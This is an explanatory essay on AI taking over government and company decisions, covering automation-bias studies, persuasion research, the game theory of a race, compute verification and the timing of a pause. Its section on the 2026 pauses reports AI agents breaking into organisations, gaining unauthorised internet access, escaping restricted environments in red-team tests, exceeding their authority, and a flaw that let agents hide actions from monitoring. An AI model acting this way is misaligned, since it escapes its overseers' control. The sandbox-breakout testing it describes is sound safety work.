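That makes deference a sensible habit for most users. But an agency employs a reviewer for the cases where the machine is wrong, and the habit does damage in those cases.

Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a labelling task with AI suggestions and found that attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age or education did, with sceptics catching more errors. Requiring participants to correct each error they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because flagging a mistake meant more work. An officer at the disability benefit agency has the same incentive if they can approve a draft with one click but must write two pages to reject it. The agency could make both choices equally laborious at almost no cost.

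Better machines may also make reviewers less alert. In a laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched cluttered images for a target, as airport staff search luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If officers missed errors at the same rates, then for a system that made ten errors in 100 cases, they would correct 8.4 on average and miss 1.6. For a system that made only one error, they would correct 0.7 and miss 0.3. Claimants would be better off with the second system, but officers would have almost no influence over its decisions.

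People who rely on AI can lose the skill of working without it, as well as the habit. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain the drop. Still, a government that counts on being able to take decisions back from AI would want to know whether its officers' skills are declining in the same way.

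The best evidence that people and AI can share work well comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In a trial of about 106,000 women, AI sorted one group's scans by risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading work. A person still read every scan, but AI decided which ones got a second reader. This works in a field where later tests reveal who was ill. A benefit agency seldom learns which of its refusals were wrong unless the claimant appeals, so it would have to test the AI against claims that officers decide without seeing the AI's draft.

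### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

AI companies have handed work to AI faster than governments have. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far its AI model Claude had automated the company's own AI research and development. According to the index, the share of this work that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic labels this level of automation AL4.

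Someone who leads a project can choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results while a superior decides whether the project goes ahead and what happens to its findings, so the figure does not mean that Claude runs a quarter of the company. Depending on how closely people supervise it, such work could be at the second step of delegation, where a person approves each result, or at the third.

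Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model could overrate work by a similar model, and the company may gain from appearing to be ahead. A constant exaggeration would not explain such a steep rise, since it would have raised the February figure too. But the way the index counts work could make a small change look large. For example, if raters scored Claude's independence from 0 to 100 and counted a project as led by Claude from 70 upwards, moving a quarter of all projects from 66 to 72 would raise the index by 25 points, although Claude had become only slightly more independent on each. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could rate a sample of the same projects by hand.

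How supervisors behave matters as much as the share of work that Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users writing software with Claude let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking everything in advance and started watching for problems. That can be better supervision than approving every step without reading it, as long as the problems are visible and someone can still undo them.

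Even so, a rise this large in six months is the strongest sign from any setting that skilled people will hand over complex work once a machine can do it. But Anthropic's staff understand AI unusually well, can measure results quickly and face fierce competition. All three are less true of a tax office, which is a reason not to expect its figures to rise as quickly.

### Influence without office

AI can also influence decisions by changing the minds of the people who make them. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often consulted AI tools for a second opinion. His office said he did not use them for sensitive matters. Outsiders cannot tell whether the tools ever changed a policy, because a prime minister does not record which of his ideas came from them.

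Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion more directly in their June 2026 comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers. The donations in that study matter because participants gave up real money, whereas in most such research they only report an opinion. An earlier study by the same team, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), helps explain how AI persuades people. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded best when they packed their replies with facts and evidence, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

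The effects on an election would probably be smaller than in the experiments, which paid people to stay in the conversation. In a campaign, listeners could walk away, and the model would face voters with firm loyalties and rivals with models of their own. People also chose the goal of the persuasion in the experiments. Such persuasion would count as a transfer of power to whoever runs the model, and to the AI itself only if it chose what to argue for.

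Most users ask for advice without anyone trying to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, used an automated classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It found severe potential for users to form a distorted view of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300, to make value judgements that were not their own in one in 2,100, and to act against their own values in one in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in between one in 50 and one in 70.

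Conversations with severe potential are rare for any one user, but a service that handles ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 of the first kind daily. Users also tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others, so a company that trained its models to please customers could make the problem worse. But the classifier mostly detected the potential for harm. It could seldom show what a person went on to do, and it could not show what they would have done after getting advice elsewhere, such as from a friend.

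### From tasks to a whole government

None of these settings comes close to AI government. They differ in how far delegation has gone:

| Setting | Step of delegation in practice | Where people keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement in Albania | Title of office, but little or no part in tenders by autumn 2026 | Officials write the criteria and award contracts |
| Lawmaking in the UAE | Advice and drafting | The cabinet approves laws |
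| Services in the UAE | Decision within delegated powers, as a plan | Depends on what each ministry lets its agents settle |
| Veterans' contracts in the United States | Advice | Staff reviewed what the program had flagged |
| Robodebt (a simple rule, not AI) | Decision within delegated powers | Tribunals and courts, after years of delay |
| Research at Anthropic | Between drafting and delegated decision for 26% of the work | People supervise |

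No government publishes the share of its decisions that officials make, or how often they overrule a machine, so no one can count how many decisions AI makes across governments. Even a full count could mislead. A state that let AI settle ten million parking fines but left one decision about war to its cabinet would have automated nearly all its decisions while giving up very little power. If officials settled the fines and AI made the decision about war, the count would show almost no automation. Decisions also depend on one another. If the cabinet based its decision about war on intelligence summaries written by AI, it might have less authority than the count suggested.

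The experiments are also limited because they test only one person checking one output. Auditors, courts, newspapers and opposition parties also check a government's decisions, and the opposition looks for mistakes because it wants to win the next election. Robodebt got past the first layer of checks, but later ones eventually stopped it. Nobody has tested how well those later checks would work if auditors, journalists and judges all relied on similar AI models, which could miss the same errors.

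### Whom people trust

Rama presented Diella to voters as an official with no relatives or friends to favour. The appeal is easy to understand, since prosecutors have charged Albania's deputy prime minister over public tenders, but El País found many Albanians sceptical from the start.

Surveys elsewhere suggest that disappointment with politicians makes people more open to AI. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm that had access to citizens' data. Across the European countries, 51% were in favour, though a clear majority in Britain was against. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has run a series of online surveys called Global Dialogues, each with about a thousand people from dozens of countries. In 2025 respondents expressed more trust in AI chatbots than in their elected representatives.

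People who answer online surveys probably use chatbots more than other people do. The comparison of trust in chatbots and representatives is also uneven, because chatbots help people write letters and agree with much of what they say, while representatives raise their taxes and may belong to a party they voted against. People might quickly lose trust in a chatbot that set their taxes.

A larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG found more caution. It questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. Yet among employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without checking it for accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes because of it. Many people evidently hand decisions to AI systems they do not fully trust, so low trust does little to prevent delegation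 at work.

Researchers who wanted to learn whether citizens would accept AI government would have to ask about specific decisions and their consequences. They could ask, for instance, whether people would let an AI system refuse their disability benefit if it made half as many mistakes as officers do but no officer could explain its reasons. A majority might accept such a system for parking fines but reject it for prison sentences, and a government that wanted consent would need to know which decisions people would let AI make.

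## Whether a slowdown could be agreed and kept

A minister can keep AI out of her own decisions without consulting other countries, but slowing AI development requires several companies and at least two governments to cooperate. Each fears that the others will carry on if it stops.

### When it pays to match a rival

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in a 2026 essay that the AI race may be less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

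Carlsmith doesn't assign values to the futures in which people survive. Suppose that a world order led by your country is worth 1 to you, one led by your rival 0.5, a shared one 0.75, and extinction 0. Slowing down together is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Rushing alone is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and letting your rival rush alone is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both countries rush and each is equally likely to finish first, the race is worth the average of 0.5 and 0.2, which is 0.35.

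| | Rival slows | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Each side does best by matching the other. If p is the probability that your rival will slow down, you should slow down when

0.675p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.5p + 0.35(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 46%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their places, and who will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling here. A government that keeps announcing that its rival will never stop gives the rival a good reason not to.

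All this assumes that both governments fear extinction. A government that sees no such risk values rushing at 1 if its rival slows and 0.75 if its rival rushes. It values slowing at only 0.75 and 0.5 in those same cases, so it will always rush. It would not even gain from a treaty, because it values slowing together and rushing together equally, at 0.75.

A government can also take the danger seriously and still race. Suppose it puts the risk at 25% if it builds superintelligence first, 35% if its rival does, and still 10% if both slow down. Rushing alone is then worth 0.75 to it and a joint slowdown 0.675, so it would rush even if it fully trusted its rival to slow down. But a race between both is worth only about 0.54 to it, so it would gain from a treaty that held both countries back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance might be enough for two governments that expect a 50% risk,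 but two governments with these lower estimates would need a way to detect and punish cheating.

The country in front has more to give up by slowing down. If your country has an 80% chance of winning a race, the race is worth 0.44 to you in Carlsmith's original example, and you should slow down only if you are at least about 58% sure that your rival will too. Your rival, who will probably lose, needs to be only about 26% sure that you will slow down.

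The case for restraint can also be stronger under other assumptions. If both countries finish a superintelligence and either one could destroy humanity, people survive only if both projects succeed. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. A race is then worth 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, which is worse than letting your rival rush alone. Nobody knows which assumptions are closest to the truth, and governments will act on what they believe.

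### Why inspectors could count chips

To detect cheating, governments would start by tracking AI chips. A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and they depend on a handful of suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines that print the circuits. Training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. An H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as nearly 60,000 American homes. A data center that size is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company.

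*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) explains how governments could use this. Barnett works at MIRI and helped draft its agreement to halt AI (he is not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize). As under Plan A, governments would move chips into registered data centres, exempting only the smallest groups of chips, and track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Devices on the chips or in the building would then distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), so customers could keep using the AI they already had.

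Engineers have built only prototypes of such devices, and nobody knows whether they would withstand tampering by a state. Two countries that did not trust the devices could let each other's inspectors see everything that ran on the chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. This would work, but it would end most of the economic benefit of AI.

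Armies may also refuse to open their data centres to inspectors. Peter Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite their deep distrust of each other. This precedent is encouraging for chips, which inspectors can count much as they counted missiles, but less so for research, because a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads and on a laptop.

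### What it would take to cheat

Better training methods let a small project do what once required a large one. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if everyone else made no progress, a project that broke the agreement with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% would catch up in about four and a half.

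But estimates of the rate vary widely. Barnett gives a range from a threefold to a sixtyfold improvement each year. If g is the yearly improvement and s is the cheat's share of the leader's compute, the cheat catches up after

ln(1/s) / ln(g) years.

| Cheat's share of compute | Threefold improvement a year | Tenfold | Sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 1% | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months |
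| 0.1% | 6.3 years | 3 years | 20 months |

Progress would probably be slower than this during a pause, because fewer people would work on AI and they would have fewer chips for experiments. But AI systems that do research themselves could make it faster.

A cheat would need chips that the inspectors had missed, such as smuggled chips, a stockpile bought before the deal, or part of a military data centre. It would also need skilled researchers, and only a fairly small number can advance frontier AI. If a government moved many of them into a secret project, someone might notice that they had stopped publishing and changed jobs. Inspectors could also interview researchers regularly, although that fails if the researchers move to a country that refuses to take part.

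Each year of continued research makes cheating easier. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years, few enough to fit in an ordinary warehouse. This is why the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as chips.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcing such restrictions within one country. Governments already outlaw some research on chemical and biological weapons, and a serious ban deters most people. He is much less optimistic about one country checking on another. The treaty against biological weapons had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. To be sure that nobody anywhere was secretly improving AI, governments would need a degree of surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

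He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years, and perhaps longer, that nobody was building an AI system able to end the world. He thinks secret research may well defeat a pause of several decades. The first guess relies on the slower estimates of progress. If training efficiency improved sixtyfold a year, a project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would defeat the pause in little more than a year.

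Ending a slowdown could be as hard as starting it. An American company that wanted to move to the next stage would have to prove that its model was safe. It could show its methods to an American regulator sworn to secrecy, as drug companies do. But if it had to show them to an international body, which would have Chinese staff or staff whom Washington suspected of working for China, they could soon reach a competitor. Countries could agree to share the methods, as Plan A's publication rules would largely require, though the leader would then give up much of its lead. Without some such arrangement, a pause might end only by collapsing.

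### How governments could lose the option

Governments may decide to slow AI only when the danger is obvious, and by then they may be unable to. Peter Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder. He considers four reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to admit inspectors, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to many owners. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new kinds of AI that need much less compute, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without help.

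The spread of chips can matter even if most of them stay in large data centres. By the 2025 figure given earlier, the world's AI compute equalled about ten million H100s. A treaty that tracked 99% of it would miss the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which is enough for a leading training run. Smuggling and ordinary sales to small buyers in many countries both add to the untracked number.

A finished model is much harder to control than a training run. It may have taken 100,000 chips to train, but a few can run it. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone, and developers save many copies during training. So even a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival, which would then have a reason to keep its own. Once anyone published such a model, inspectors would have to watch very small groups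 of chips all over the world.

Barnett defines dangerous models broadly, as any that could substantially help to build something catastrophic or that someone could modify to do so. This is hard to reconcile with his view that today's models are safe enough to keep using. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research under supervision, and that research aims to build more capable models. If such systems count as dangerous, AI may already be passing the point beyond which governments cannot manage it by watching only large data centres. Barnett admits that nobody can say where this point is or measure how close it is.

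He concludes that governments should act early by requiring new chips to report their location, keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection, and encouraging small customers to rent compute instead of buying chips. AI companies would have to report what their models can do, and the United States and China would exchange information about their data centres. None of this would stop anyone from training a model now. The political drawback is that governments and a few large cloud companies would have more say over who can use compute. Uncertainty about the deadline could justify acting early in almost any year, so the argument is strongest for steps like these, which governments could drop if the danger turned out to be small.

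### The pauses of 2026

AI companies tested voluntary restraint several times in 2026. On 24 February Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety rules. Under the old policy, the company had promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the terms of Carlsmith's example, it would no longer slow down while its rivals rushed. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI later stopped some of their work.

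| Company and time | What set it off | What stopped, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Some training for two weeks; its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Followed its models' break-ins at three organisations during faulty security tests | Riskier training exercises, for several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model's unauthorised access to the internet | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days |
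| OpenAI, late September | Tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authority | The model's public release, planned for October |
| Anthropic, November to January or later | No incident; the company raised its safety standard | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work in August. The next day, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry's mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. That month, xAI released Grok 4.6 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model. These launches show that competitors kept selling new products, but they are weak evidence about training,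 since companies finish training a model before they launch it.

Accounts of OpenAI's September pause in training give different reasons for it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects it to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Both things happened, but OpenAI says the second triggered the pause.

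OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports, restarted training 11 days after stopping. So even a very short pause can be useful if engineers can find and fix the problem. Outsiders cannot fully judge how useful this one was. In a review earlier in the year, METR and the research group Redwood had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

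Anthropic's delay in November is the most interesting case because nothing had gone wrong. The company put off pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, for six weeks. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will start in January at the earliest. Amodei says he will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by then. Smaller research projects continue, and he expects them to make up for part of the lost time.

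A company that pauses while it is ahead, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead, can delay the whole field by no more than the length of its lead. Suppose Anthropic would have finished its next model in March, and its closest competitor would finish an equally capable one in April. A six-week pause would move Anthropic's model to the middle of April, but the competitor's would still arrive in April, so the pause would slow progress by one month at most.

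No company is known to have paused because a competitor did. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the summer, but after incidents of their own. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI responded by proposing an adjustable cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The cap would rise as safety methods improved. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said its September pause had put it at a real disadvantage to competitors.

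Investors may be more patient than that suggests. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it listed on the stock exchange. A broker also recommended the shares that day and a major index added them, so the rise suggests that investors did not panic but does not show that they welcomed the pause.

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. If competitors agree to delay their products, the authorities may treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei now says only a law can make every company comply. Among other things, he proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before a company may use a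 much stronger new model to improve the next one. This would slow the use of AI to speed up AI research, and it would apply to every company, including reckless ones.

### What governments agreed

The American government has not enacted such a law. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. He had said a few days earlier that the United States would not put on the brakes, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" AI.

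He took the same position at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, where he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* quotes him describing superintelligence as almost entirely good, with some bad elements that people must manage carefully. A president who believed this would see little benefit in a slowdown, and would resemble the player in Carlsmith's example who sees no risk of extinction and always rushes.

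The difference between the two leaders may also reflect which country is ahead in AI. If China's models are several months behind, it has less to lose from a joint slowdown, so Xi's appeal is not strong evidence that he fears AI more than Trump does. The appeal is still useful to anyone who wants a deal, since China could sign for reasons other than fear.

The United States and China have agreed on smaller steps. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that a new dialogue would meet by November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the two sides aimed to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents through a direct channel (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

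After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions that AI makes, and not to let AI act on its own in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the account by China's state news agency, which mentions only Xi's general wish to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety but gives no terms. A promise about military decisions would limit the authority armies give to AI, but not how fast either country develops it. It would also be hard to check, because an officer who approves every target an AI system proposes still counts as involved.

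Three days before the summit, Washington announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. This could help with Peter Barnett's first task, since licences create a record of where chips go. But Beijing objected strongly and threatened countermeasures. Export controls that one country imposes on another do little to convince either country that the other will hold back when it could race.

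### How long a delay could last

Companies have paused work for days or weeks, but each did so alone, mostly after an incident, and usually paused only part of its work. Anthropic has only just begun a six-week delay to its next model, and it can end the delay at any time.

A delay of several months would probably need an American law, but it might not need China's agreement. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Congress made all American companies stop and Chinese companies kept going, the United States could wait perhaps half a year, or a year at best, before it lost the lead. The wait would be shorter if Chinese researchers learned from American work in the meantime. Nobody has tried such a law, but it would also solve the antitrust problem of companies agreeing among themselves to stop.

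Delays of years have only been proposed. They would need both countries to agree, and the talks so far have covered warnings, testing and weapons, not limits on training. The technical means of verifying a delay are incomplete but achievable, because most of the compute is in places that inspectors could find. For delays of decades, governments would have to control research in other countries as well, and no one has shown how to do that without either trusting a rival's word or watching very many people.

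The political will for a slowdown might appear in Washington and Beijing within weeks of a shock, but registering the world's chips and building monitors that both sides trust would take much longer. A government that had seen little risk might decide it was in a stag hunt if an AI system did serious damage, or if clear evidence emerged that one was hiding its aims. Carlsmith notes that countries make enormous efforts once they feel threatened. In the Second World War the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. Governments that had prepared the registries and monitors beforehand could use that will to agree a slowdown. Others would have to choose between racing and relying on a promise they could not check. If someone published a model able to do AI research on a few chips, they might not have even that choice.

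## What a delay would achieve

Suppose the United States and China agreed to slow AI down and kept to the agreement for ten years. Even if AI still came to govern in the end, the delay could lower the chance of a catastrophe on the way. It could also change the terms on which AI governs, such as whether voters can still dismiss it.

The date matters to people alive today. A woman of 70 who wants to live under human government could do so for most of her remaining years if AI took over in 2040 instead of 2030. A neighbour who expects AI to govern better would have to wait ten more years for it. The date is a reason for delay only to people who think AI government would be worse. Arguments for delay that could persuade everyone else have to rest on safety and on the terms on which AI takes over.

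### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to develop superintelligence, given the risk of catastrophe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who puts the gun down is safe. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without one she will probably die within months, so she should wait for a better surgeon only if she is likely to live until one arrives. Ageing and disease will likewise kill everyone now alive unless medicine improves enormously, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could improve it that much.

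In his simplest calculation, people must launch superintelligence now or never. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old does today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

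which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would allow a risk of no more than a third.

An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the share of humanity that dies at the launch. A launch that killed 96 of every 100 people would then still raise average life expectancy, because the other four would live so long. When a reader objected, Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only what would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable.

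In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. When he posted the paper on a forum, he warned in a preface that the best date also depends on important factors he had left out. In a reply to readers, he called counting only these interests one possible part of a more plausible view, and said he would not endorse it all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still condemns the paper as an argument for speeding up AI. Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, is one of the people whose interests Bostrom means to count.

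### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after researchers have made AI safer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derived a rule for choosing the moment, which Bostrom cites. Let r be the probability that a launch fails, and let h be the yearly risk that something else kills the person, or ends the civilisation, during the wait. If only reaching a good outcome counts, the chance of success after waiting t years is

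e^(−ht) × (1 − r).

Waiting another year raises the chance of success by however much r falls. The expected loss from waiting that year is about h(1 − r), because someone who dies during the wait loses only the chance of success she had. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as r falls by more than h(1 − r) a year.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, suggests two values for h. For an individual, he uses 0.75% a year, because about 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. For civilisation as a whole, he uses 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, to cover existential catastrophes that don't come from AI, such as an engineered pandemic.

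Suppose, using invented numbers, that r starts at 20% and shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every five years. In the first year it falls by 3.6 percentage points. At h = 0.75%, waiting that year loses only about 0.6 points, so it is clearly worthwhile. But r falls more slowly each year, and after about 8.6 years further waiting loses more than it gains. By then the chance of living to see a good outcome has risen from 80% to about 90%. At h = 0.1%, the best delay is about 18.5 years, and civilisation's chance of success rises to almost 98%.

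In this example, a two-year delay would raise an individual's chance from 80% to 85%, about half the gain from the best delay. The extra year or two that Amodei asks for could therefore be valuable even if it is much too short.

The result changes if researchers make faster or slower progress:

| Years for the launch risk to shrink by a factor of e | Best delay at h = 0.75% | Best delay at h = 0.1% |
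|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 5 | 8.6 years | 18.5 years |
| 20 | 8.5 years | 46 years |
| 40 | None | 66 years |
| 300 | None | None |

Bostrom finds the same pattern in his more detailed models. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little while people go on dying. If the risk took 40 years to shrink by a factor of e, someone who waited ten years for her own sake would reduce her chance of a good outcome from 80% to 78%.

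This is a problem for people who want a long halt because they think alignment is extremely hard. Their case depends on the halt improving safety at a reasonable rate, which seems less likely the harder alignment is. Bostrom's one exception is when the risk is extremely high and nearly constant. Never launching is then best, because his model also counts the years people live before a launch.

Bostrom sets h at 2.5% for individuals, because people with an average of 40 years left die at an average rate of one in 40 a year. In the example, that would reduce the best delay to about three years. Carlsmith thinks the figure is much too high, though he has not fully traced the disagreement. Most of it probably comes from age, since most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and their risk of dying is low now but will rise. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out at 0.78% of humanity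 a year. Carlsmith's number is better for a delay of a few years, but over several decades the people now alive would die at a much higher rate.

Carlsmith concludes that if the world could start and stop a slowdown sensibly, a delay of at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, would probably be worth it. He gives great weight to future generations, which favours the lower value of h. He also doubts that Bostrom's model describes what people want, because it implies that they should be obsessed with staying alive until superintelligence arrives, and hardly anyone is.

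But Carlsmith also criticises advocates of delay who would wait for something like a proof of safety. In the example, civilisation should launch once r has fallen to about 0.5%, because after that the other dangers outweigh the benefit of waiting.

### People who cannot wait

The best date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% risk of dying each year. If that risk stayed the same, she would want to wait about 20 years in the example above. Anyone whose risk is over 5% a year, as it is for many people in their eighties, would want to launch at once.

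Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time left. Concern for relatives might shift people's preferences in either direction, as when an old man wants a later launch for his granddaughter's sake or she wants an earlier one for his.

Binder points out that a leader who fears for his own country will use a higher h than humanity as a whole should. Suppose the launch risk falls by 10% of its value each year. At h = 0.1%, humanity should wait until the risk is about 1%. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch once the risk fell to about 9%. If researchers then published a technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8%, that government would launch immediately, even though humanity would do better to wait.

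### Early or late

Bostrom also asks when a pause would do the most good. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a sufficiently capable system and before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself instead of its predecessors. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and very little after that. On these assumptions, the best pause often comes at that point and lasts from a few months to a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since in many cases developers should also hurry to reach the point where they pause.

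Tests would help determine when to end the pause. In one version of the model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. It would still pass five tests in a row about a third of the time, so a few passes would be weak evidence that a system is safe. Bostrom therefore recommends deciding when to end the pause as evidence comes in, rather than fixing a date in advance.

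The forum post *AI pause: the case for ASAP* finds the usual reasons for pausing late very questionable, including the idea that a more advanced AI would help safety research during the pause. Bostrom's plan depends on stopping at the right moment. A company that had hurried to reach that moment would probably have competitors close behind, and governments would have had less time to prepare the inspections that a joint pause needs. The plan also assumes a burst of safety progress after that point. If safety improved at the same rate before and after it, developers would have much less reason to hurry towards it.

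### Better terms, if institutions improve

The waiting rule can also cover the terms on which AI comes to govern. Let g be the chance that these terms are acceptable, provided the launch itself doesn't end in catastrophe. The chance of a safe launch on acceptable terms is then

e^(−ht) × (1 − r) × g.

A delay raises g only if institutions improve during it, and they could get worse. Suppose g starts at 60% and loses one sixtieth of its value each year, because ministries keep handing decisions to existing AI systems and the officials who could take those decisions back retire. In the example with h = 0.75%, the best delay would shrink from 8.6 years to about three. If g grew at that rate instead, waiting would be worthwhile for as long as the growth continued.

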